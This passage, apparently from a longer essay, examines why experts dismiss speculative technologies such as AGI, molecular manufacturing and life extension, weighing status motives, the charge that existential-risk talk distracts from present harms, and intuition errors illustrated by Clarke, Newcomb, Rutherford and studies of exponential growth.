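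In *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes how newcomers learned what not to say. He recalls that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. A profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes his co-founder Demis Hassabis hesitating on a stage in August 2010 before saying "AGI". Talking about AGI could evidently hurt a researcher's standing, but the people who rolled their eyes may have sincerely thought the idea was silly.

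In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, criticized the panel of AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University. The panel had written, without giving an argument, that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks, though he found it odd to defend a field by saying that it would never reach its goal.

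Russell presented this as a suspicion, and the panel's sentence supports it less well than he suggests. The panel was writing about a race of robots like those in the movies, and it qualified its claim with "probably". He took this to mean that human-level AI is impossible, which is a much stronger claim. Most of his article answers the skeptics' technical objections, and those answers don't depend on his guess about motives.

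### Nanotechnology

In nanotechnology, the two sides argued in print while Congress was deciding what to fund. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules one at a time, a process he later called molecular manufacturing. He also warned that self-copying assemblers might spread out of control, the "gray goo" scenario. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Three months later, in a widely read *Wired* article, the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up self-replicating technologies as too dangerous.

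Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had testified to Congress in support of a nanotechnology program, replied in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could not work. He argued that a machine would have to hold all the nearby atoms to control a chemical reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins already build molecules precisely without them.

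Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but said they work in water and so could not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would position molecules mechanically. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

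That same week President Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House had earlier passed a version that called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, something chemists already knew was possible. The initiative's money went overwhelmingly to areas such as materials, electronics and medicine. In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler argued that researchers from many fields had used the glamour of his idea to win money for unrelated work. He argued that they then defined nanotechnology to exclude his idea because they feared public alarm would endanger the money.

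The evidence of motive is stronger in nanotechnology than in AI, because Smalley said openly that he worried about frightening the public. But he also had a technical objection, and he credited Drexler's book with drawing him into the field. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, as Smalley would have expected, but very few people have had the money to try.

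### The biology of aging

Biologists of aging were embarrassed by an older history of rejuvenation treatments. In the 1920s, surgeons grafted slices of monkey testicle into men who wanted to regain their youth, and serious researchers spent decades trying to distance themselves from such treatments. Congress did not create a federal institute for the field until 1974. By the 1990s, clinics were selling hormones and supplements as "anti-aging medicine".

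In 2002, 51 scientists led by S. Jay Olshansky, Leonard Hayflick and Bruce Carnes issued a statement warning that no product on the market had been proven to slow, stop or reverse human aging, and that some could be harmful.

In *The War on "Anti-Aging Medicine"* (2003), Robert Binstock, a political scientist and former president of the Gerontological Society of America, accepted that the scientists behind the campaign wanted to protect the public from fraud. But he argued that they were also, in large measure, defending their field's hard-won legitimacy and its research funding by distinguishing themselves from the clinics. That distinction was hard to make because some researchers on their side were also looking for ways to slow aging.

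Binstock's account convincingly explains why so many scientists went to the trouble of issuing a joint statement. It gives no reason to think the statement was wrong, and the clinics could have refuted it with one good trial.

The statement is also a poor example of dismissal, because it concerned products on sale and its signers supported research into slowing aging. In 2006 Olshansky and three colleagues called for spending $3 billion a year on such research, with the goal of delaying aging by about seven years. Concern for the field's standing may have influenced the size of that goal. Seven years was a respectable ambition, but many of the same biologists rejected SENS, Aubrey de Grey's far more ambitious program to repair the damage of aging.

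### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compares skepticism about superintelligence with the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt. From the 1950s, cigarette companies claimed that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, in order to avoid regulation. Fossil-fuel companies later did much the same. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it. Baum calls skepticism politicized when people voice it in public for some purpose other than improving understanding of the subject.

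Baum saw hints of motivated skepticism about superintelligence among academics, public intellectuals and companies. AI researchers might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, because earlier hype had ended in cuts. A public intellectual might do so to protect a favorite story about the world. Baum's example was the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts suit a broader narrative of human progress, though Baum knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives. Company leaders might do so to avoid regulation. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both expressed skepticism, and one observer guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as friendly and tame.

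Baum acknowledged that this amounts to little, since no skeptic was running advertising campaigns and most of the debate was civil. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but later apologized. A survey of 45 AGI projects found only two that dismissed concerns about risk. Baum also noted that AI researchers had little need to defend their jobs during a boom. He took no side on whether the skeptics were right, but he heads an institute that studies catastrophic risks, so he has a professional interest in people taking such risks seriously.

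His comparison with tobacco has the same weakness as the word "denial", since the cigarette companies disputed measurements and AI's skeptics dispute forecasts. Historians also know the cigarette companies' motives from internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release, but nobody has produced similar documents from AI's skeptics.

### Separating status from experience

A memo in which a skeptic privately expected AGI soon but advised colleagues to deny it would be strong evidence of a status motive. Without one, researchers can still look for situations in which people concerned about status would act differently from people who doubt forecasts because of bad experience with them.

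A confidential survey is one way to test whether researchers express doubt mainly for appearances, because those who do should predict earlier dates when nobody will see their names. A rough comparison is possible for 2016, when the AI100 panel wrote that superhuman robots were probably impossible and Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. This suggests that the field was less dismissive in private than in its best-known public report. But the panel and the survey involved different people, and the panel focused mainly on the years up to 2030. A proper test would ask the same people the same question in public and in confidence.

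If status drives doubt, people with secure jobs should doubt less. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department, held a Royal Society professorship until he retired, so he could offend the Science Research Council without risking his job. Yet he sided with Lighthill. This seems to be only weak evidence against the status explanation, because Lighthill's report favored the kind of work Longuet-Higgins did. He had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for this approach. Michie, who attacked the report and asked for more money, could have lost his laboratory. Each man's scientific opinion matched his interests, so neither case shows whether status drives doubt.

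Timing might also help show whether doubt comes from status or experience, since doubt based on status should fade when the rewards change and doubt based on experience when the results do. In AI, however, the results and the rewards improved together, so the people who walked away from Legg and later applied to DeepMind may have been persuaded by better systems or attracted by better salaries. The best case to study would be a funding cut unrelated to results, such as the restrictions Congress put on American military research in 1973. If researchers who depended on that money became more skeptical of human-level AI than other researchers did, bad experience could hardly be the reason. Haigh's figures for those years cover only the number of people in the field, not their opinions.

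There is good evidence that concern for reputation changed what researchers called their work and which goals they admitted to, but little evidence that it changed what they believed. The effect on public statements could still be harmful. If researchers lose standing by examining a question, few will examine it, and outsiders may mistake the lack of interest for a considered judgment.

### The pressure to believe

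Money and prestige now favor bold claims about AI. Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) traces how AGI went from a fringe concept to a central belief of the technology industry, and argues that the belief serves the financial interests of powerful companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that AI companies tilt public debate by constantly promising that AGI is near. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". Much like Russell and Baum, these critics can show who benefits from a belief, but not that the believers hold it for that reason.

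AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with cigarette executives, who responded to bad news by asking for more research. Experts for Meta and YouTube did something similar in court when the companies were accused of designing addictive products. AI executives, on this account, talk about existential risk instead. In 2018, Baum had allowed that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, and compared this to greenwashing, in which companies advertise their concern for the environment. But if both doubt and alarm can help a company avoid regulation, knowing that it wants to do so doesn't help predict which it will express.

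The pressure is social as well as financial. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that being a skeptic is the worst thing a person can be in the AI world. In the policy and legal discussions he has attended, people who question claims about AGI apologize for coming across as skeptics and insist that they are not. He thinks this ritual gives them credibility by showing commitment to the group. He describes people who worry about AI risk as well-meaning experts.

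Salvaggio, like Legg, is reporting his own experience. By their accounts, a researcher could lose respect for talking about AGI around 2010, but by 2025 a policy expert could lose it for doubting AGI. If so, status is a poor explanation for people who still express doubts inside AI companies or at AI policy meetings. It may better explain skepticism elsewhere, such as in a university department where colleagues already dislike the technology industry. Proponents' incentives have changed too. Legg risked ridicule when he talked about AGI in 2010, whereas a founder who predicts it today may be trying to raise money.

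## The charge of distraction

Critics say that talk of radical futures draws attention, money and expertise away from problems that technology is already causing. Proponents accuse their critics of being too absorbed in present politics to ask what is coming. Either complaint can be true even if everyone is sincere, since an honest forecast can still take up time that other problems need.

### From "if" to "then"

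The philosopher Alfred Nordmann developed the critics' complaint in the most detail, in response to hopes for nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to a growing literature on the ethics of human enhancement that discussed immortality and mind-reading machines as though they were coming. In *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones recalls meeting Nordmann at a working group on the subject outside Edinburgh, where Nordmann began by saying that he wasn't really in favor of studying it at all.

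Nordmann's target is an argument that begins with a possibility and ends with a duty. His clearest example concerns aging:

1. If people could ever stop aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this.
2. The speaker then takes it for granted that research can deliver the treatment within some relevant period.
3. Anyone who questions the research is therefore complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support it, however unlikely it is to succeed.

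The conclusion depends on the second step, for which the speaker has given no evidence. Nordmann finds the same unsupported step in other debates. One argument is that lawyers should start protecting mental privacy because a brain implant might one day read thoughts. Another is that governments should prepare for an age of abundance because molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years.

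Extrapolating from a growth curve makes it easier to forget that a prediction is conditional. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The best speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But that date depends on what "a similar rate" means. Patients would have reached the pace of speech around 2013 if the speed had kept rising twentyfold every four years, but would have managed only about 22 letters a minute in 2020 if it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year.

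Nordmann considers such arguments credulous. He doubts that people can coherently imagine being something other than human, so he thinks they have no standpoint for judging an "enhanced" humanity. He also argues that these arguments are a distraction, because ethical concern is scarce and ethicists who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. His example of a neglected subject is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but also give a device disturbing influence over a patient's movements and moods.

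Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. Politicians and the public first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody asked ethicists to plan for life in a flooded world. He does not object to improbable scenarios as thought experiments, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, from which philosophers have learned a good deal without believing in it.

In a reply published in 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that what matters is how much is at stake. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. She argued that restricting ethics to likely scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of the most important work ethicists do. She also noted that Nordmann doesn't attribute the accusation of murder to anyone.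 The closest he comes is quoting Aubrey de Grey's much milder claim that there is no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating aging.

Roache is right that a low probability alone does not make a subject unworthy of attention. But her approach still requires an estimate of that probability, and estimates vary enormously for a technology that nobody has built. If an ethicist multiplies a guess of 1% by a terrible enough outcome, the result will outweigh almost any present problem. This is close to the slide Nordmann described, except that the ethicist uses a guessed number where evidence is missing.

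Others have defended speculation for what it adds to present debates. Michelfelder, in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, recalls that the worry in 2003 was that ethicists were lagging behind nanotechnology. Within a few years, Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip were complaining that ethicists had run too far ahead. Michelfelder suggests that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

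Nordmann's own test for which futures deserve scrutiny now supports discussing superintelligence. He wants ethicists to examine the visions that explicitly guide current research. OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested $13 billion, describes its mission as making AGI benefit everyone, a goal few laboratories had in 2007. Nordmann would presumably want ethicists to question that goal rather than plan for its success, but they could hardly question it without discussing it.

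### Too much imagination or too little

Jones used Nordmann's argument in a dispute with transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. They had objected on several blogs after he criticized a forthcoming television series about the future. In his reply, *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* (Jones, 2007), he borrowed the phrase "superlative technology discourse" from Dale Carrico, a rhetorician at Berkeley, to name the kind of futurism he disliked.

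A blogger called Roko accused Jones and Carrico of wanting to stop people from using their imaginations. He wrote that transhumanists try to see far ahead and probably make many errors, so nobody should treat AGI or advanced nanotechnology as certain. He asked only that people take them seriously as possibilities.

Jones answered that the transhumanists had too little imagination. They seemed to him to share one fixed vision, which was becoming dated, and to be unable to imagine the many other ways the future might go. He was happy to imagine a factory that could make matter as easy to rearrange as software, because doing so might teach economists something. But he thought futurism was really about the hopes and fears of the present, and that transhumanists had come to believe their thought experiments.

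In the comments, one reader replied that he followed a wide range of competing technologies, but he described many of them as different paths to a similar result, which was more or less Jones's complaint. Jones also pointed out that six authoritative projections published between 1997 and 2001 had put the 2007 price of oil at around $18 a barrel, when the actual price was several times higher. This is good evidence against relying on a single vision of the future. But it also supports Roko, because if experts can be so wrong about oil ten years ahead, those who consider AGI remote may also be wrong. Jones himself thought that AGI needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, so he was not necessarily claiming that it was far off.

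### Superintelligence and present harms

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, applied the charge to superintelligence in a December 2025 essay for Noema. He argues that while people debate whether AGI might eliminate humanity, they ignore warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who are traumatized by the material they filter. He thinks governments have followed the same pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models, and Britain set up a task force for extreme risks.

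O'Sullivan's Noema essay is most persuasive about careers. Philanthropists who worry about superintelligence have paid for research on it, universities have opened centers for that research, and young academics can see where the money and prestige are. A researcher who spends five years on controlling superintelligence can't spend them on workplace surveillance.

O'Sullivan's examples from government are weaker. He acknowledges that the executive order also dealt with civil rights, competition, labor and discrimination. President Trump had revoked the order almost a year before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan would also need to show that lawmakers would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, because governments neglected such workers long before the subject drew wide attention.

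Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's "if and then" to the same debate. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They also cite critics who say that SB 1047, a California bill to make AI companies responsible for preventing catastrophes, steered American debate toward speculative threats.

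These complaints include two testable claims. One is that hearing about distant catastrophes makes people worry less about present harms. The other is that institutions that take up distant risks then do less about present ones.

### Does worry about one risk displace another?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and another 4,800 Americans for the third in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

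The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers realized this question mixed different judgments, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that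 were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5) | – | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
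| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the changes in ratings of those harms should be negative, and only one is. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a slight rise. It wasn't an exact repetition, because its participants rated every statement, while those in the second study rated one from each category. Still, the published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the third study.

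In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential warnings do not consistently distract people from immediate harms, and the evidence supports this for a single exposure. But five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments did not track whether the effects lasted or changed participants' behavior.

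The rating scales also let people become more worried about everything at once. Rankings force a choice, and the researchers collected some in the earlier studies, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Budgets and parliamentary timetables also force choices, so the experiments don't show whether talk of superintelligence affects how foundations spend their money, what experts work on or how legislators use their time. Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the paper's title. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

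### Does it change what institutions do?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) address the institutional claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The critics' further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

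Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy. Companies still respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill critics blamed for steering the debate, but signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems.

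They think the further premise fails because attention is not always zero-sum. A rule aimed at present harms may also reduce future ones. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer might spend its effort removing bias from training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues show that critics have asserted much of this without evidence, but the paper's own evidence consists mostly of examples. These don't rule out distraction, since a governor who signed one deepfake bill might have signed a second if the legislature had spent less time on SB 1047. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

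For broader data they rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk. Public interest in existential risk surged in the spring of 2023, but most searches for present harms and for the people who campaign against them held steady or rose. They should have fallen if existential risk had crowded out other concerns. A rough statistical model suggested that copyright may have been an exception. Funding also continued. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

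Some of the evidence supported the charge. At the international AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The hosts explained that other bodies were already handling present harms, but ministers who attended spent most of those sessions on future dangers.

The review could cover only the few months after the surge, when interest in most of the topics it tracked was growing. In a growing field, present harms can gain money and attention and still receive less than they otherwise would have. Grunewald came to think that people should argue directly about how likely and how serious each risk is. Whether three roundtables on superintelligence are a distraction depends on whether it is a real danger, since even one would be too many if it were not.

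### Politics and the long view

Some futurists agree that their colleagues pay too little attention to politics. Mike Treder co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose warnings about molecular manufacturing were one of Nordmann's examples. By 2009 he was at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which studies the social effects of new technology. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) wrote that the institute should promote principles that could guide technology toward good outcomes, rather than champion one vision of the future or predict that any particular technology would arrive.

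Treder argued that companies and governments shape a technology through disputes about money, regulation and use long before anyone knows whether it will transform the world, so someone who cares about the distant outcome should take part in current political debates. He quoted the futurist Jamais Cascio, who complained that leading proponents of the Singularity described the future without politics or culture, though both were likely to shape any intelligence explosion.

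Treder first presented a poll as evidence that his readers shared his caution, since only 6% seemed to agree that a Singularity was certain before 2050. He later added an apology because the software had measured each statement's share of all the "agree" responses, not the percentage of people who agreed. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, but the argument is incomplete because an institute can't use principles such as fairness or safety alone to decide whether to work on AI or nanotechnology next year. It also needs at least a rough forecast, and Treder did still want his colleagues to study trends and build scenarios.

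The blogger Scott Alexander thought that politics had begun to replace the future as the subject of futurism. Alexander (2017), in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, attacked "Know Thy Futurist", a *Boston Review* article that sorted futurists by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a Singularity. By his account, the article described each group's race, sex, wealth and supposed insecurities in detail but did not address whether a Singularity would happen. Its five examples of technologies worth worrying about were all forms of algorithmic bias. It also claimed that to the average person a Singularity would be no different from a world in which automated decisions already work against them. Alexander objected that a Singularity might kill the average person.

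Alexander uses Samuel Madden as an example of what politics can do to futurism. In 1733 Madden, an Anglican clergyman in Ireland, published *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a novel made up of letters sent back in time from the late 1990s. According to Alexander, Madden imagined no new technology, and his correspondents wrote mainly to report that Catholics were still terrible.

Alexander is hostile to the *Boston Review* article, and his claim that most writing about the future now resembles it is only an impression. His argument that present and future concerns do not compete is more convincing. The organizers of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI were mainly interested in superintelligence, yet they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, and the participants endorsed principles that called for work on both. He compares the people working on these two problems to climate scientists,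 some of whom study hurricanes while others study the eventual flooding of cities, and neither group accuses the other of wasting time.

His complaint doesn't fit Nordmann, who examined the technical claims about brain implants in some detail and gave reasons for doubting them. It fits O'Sullivan better, who mentions that predictions of human-level AI have slipped for decades but says his proposals, such as giving workers a say over the algorithms that manage them, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. That is a fair defense of the proposals, since those workers need help either way. But his charge that governments give superintelligence too much attention does depend on how likely it is to arrive.

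## Weak imagination, fear and errors of intuition

Skeptics could also be wrong even if they are sincere and have nothing to gain from their doubts. Proponents have long suspected that people find it hard to imagine unfamiliar machines, grasp rapid growth or accept a frightening conclusion. Psychologists have tested some of these suspicions in experiments, but rarely on beliefs about technology.

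### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke set out the best-known version of this explanation in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The book began as a series of essays for *Playboy*, according to Clarke's foreword, reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025). Two chapters, both called "Hazards of Prophecy", examine experts who declared something impossible shortly before someone did it. Clarke blamed two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the facts needed but won't follow them to their conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that nobody has discovered yet.

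Clarke summed up these cases in what became known as his first law. He wrote that an eminent, elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong.

His main example of a failure of nerve was Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of the time. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb wrote that whether people would ever fly depended first of all on scientific discoveries still to be made. He returned to the subject in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first flight. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, gives what he considered the fundamental difficulty. If an inventor enlarges a flying machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. Doubling every dimension therefore makes the machine eight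 times as heavy with only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load.

Newcomb's geometry was right, and engineers had known it for years, though they treated the maximum size of an aircraft as an open question. He set that limit too low. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so an aircraft with twice the load on each square foot of wing can stay up by flying about 41% faster. Designers can also change the proportions and use lighter engines. Newcomb did consider speed, but he could not see how a pilot who depended on it could slow down to land without falling.

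Newcomb's conclusion was narrower than Clarke's retelling suggests. He said that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. Today in Science History quotes him as thinking it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He allowed for undiscovered facts, but wrongly thought that flight needed them. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the chapter in which Clarke insists that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

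On spaceflight, Clarke quoted a 1926 calculation by the chemist A. W. Bickerton. Bickerton worked out that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself into space, let alone a passenger.

The figures are about right, but Bickerton assumed that the fuel has to make the journey too. A rocket burns its fuel on the way and leaves the exhaust behind, so many grams of fuel can supply the energy for each gram that escapes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant equation in 1903:

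final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

If all the energy in nitroglycerine went into propelling the exhaust, the exhaust would leave the rocket at about 3.5 kilometers a second. A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometers a second to escape the Earth. By Bickerton's own figures, it could do so if it started out roughly 24 times as heavy as it finished. A real rocket would need more fuel than that because of gravity, air resistance and wasted heat, but spaceflight would still be possible, though expensive.

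Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of using atomic energy were "moonshine". Newspapers shortened the remark. According to the cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), he said that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Badash (1986) quotes a more careful version, in which Rutherford referred only to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

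Rutherford had good reason to doubt that splitting atoms could be a source of power. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Both are positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit their target and the experiments used far more energy than they released. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of a way around the problem while crossing a London street. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, those two could release four, and after 80 such steps there would be more than 10^24 neutrons.

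The story may be a little too neat. In *England 1933*, Szilard recalls only that the idea came to him in the fall of that year, and the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog Restricted Data that people dispute the exact timing. Szilard also knew of no element that would behave as he needed. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium, more than five years later, and the first controlled chain reaction followed in December 1942. Rutherford's statement, with its qualifications, was therefore true when he made it, but it was a poor guide to the next ten years. Few people who heard the word "moonshine" would have expected a working reactor by 1942.

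*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, retells as a warning an exchange between two physicists. Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, whether a chain reaction was a serious prospect. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi's estimate was reasonable at the time, but nobody could have learned it from his first answer.

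### Dismissals that proved right

Clarke chose his cases because the experts in them had been wrong, so the cases can't show how often experts are wrong. The Academy of Sciences in Paris was right to dismiss perpetual motion machines in 1775, when it decided to stop examining designs for them. Physicists had not yet formulated the law of conservation of energy, which such machines would break, and the academy was relying largely on a long record of failures.

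Other prospects failed without breaking any law of physics. In 1960 Buckminster Fuller proposed a dome two miles wide over the middle of Manhattan. Ford had recently shown a model of the Nucleon, a car meant to run on a small nuclear reactor. Anyone who laughed at either idea would have been right, because the dome would have cost too much for what it offered, and the car's reactor would have needed heavy shielding to protect the people near it.

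In 2008, Steven Pinker argued against the Singularity by pointing to the domed cities and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood. Being able to picture a future, he wrote, is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. He had made a similar comparison earlier in *Technology Review*. Foresight Institute's *MIT psychologist vs frightening predictions* quotes his suggestion that public revulsion might cause genetic engineering of the human brain to share the fate of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner.

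Pinker is right that a vivid picture of a future technology is not evidence that it will arrive, and the point applies equally to people who reject a technology because they can't picture it. His objection is weaker against proponents who give other reasons. I. J. Good's case for an intelligence explosion, for example, depends on whether machines could design better machines, and a reader can assess that without picturing anything. Pinker's examples also mix technologies that engineers couldn't make practical with ones that nobody wanted enough to pay for. Lack of demand seems unlikely to hold back AI or longer lives.

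A list like Clarke's can mislead. Suppose that experts assess 1,000 far-fetched proposals, of which only 20 can work. They dismiss 950 of the 980 that can't work and 15 of the 20 that can. More than 98% of their dismissals are correct, so Clarke's first law is badly wrong about them, yet a later writer could fill a chapter with the 15 mistakes. The experts would still be unreliable at spotting great inventions, because they missed three-quarters of the proposals that could work.

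Believers in almost anything can use such a list. *Historical Perspective*, on a website for perpetual motion enthusiasts, retells the story of Newcomb's error at length. It states that the Wright brothers succeeded with principles completely unknown to physics. This contradicts Clarke, but it is more encouraging than his version to someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

Lists of successful prophets have the same defect. Denrell (2010) argues that correctly predicting a rare event may be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often makes extreme forecasts on thin evidence will occasionally be right about such an event, while a careful forecaster seldom predicts anything so unlikely. Szilard's reputation as a prophet should therefore depend on all his forecasts.

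To find out how reliable dismissals are, a researcher would have to choose them before knowing how they turned out, perhaps by taking every technology that a few scientific magazines assessed in the 1950s. The sample would have to include proposals since forgotten. The researcher would record whether each expert said "never", "not for fifty years" or "not worth the money", because different evidence would refute each claim, and would score the enthusiasts' promises by the same rules. Some cases would remain hard to score. A claim of "never" can't be confirmed, only refuted, and an influential dismissal may discourage the work that would have refuted it, as Drexler's supporters say happened with assemblers.

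### Judging exponential growth

Psychologists have evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked them to estimate its 1979 value by intuition. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. About 90% of participants guessed less than half that.

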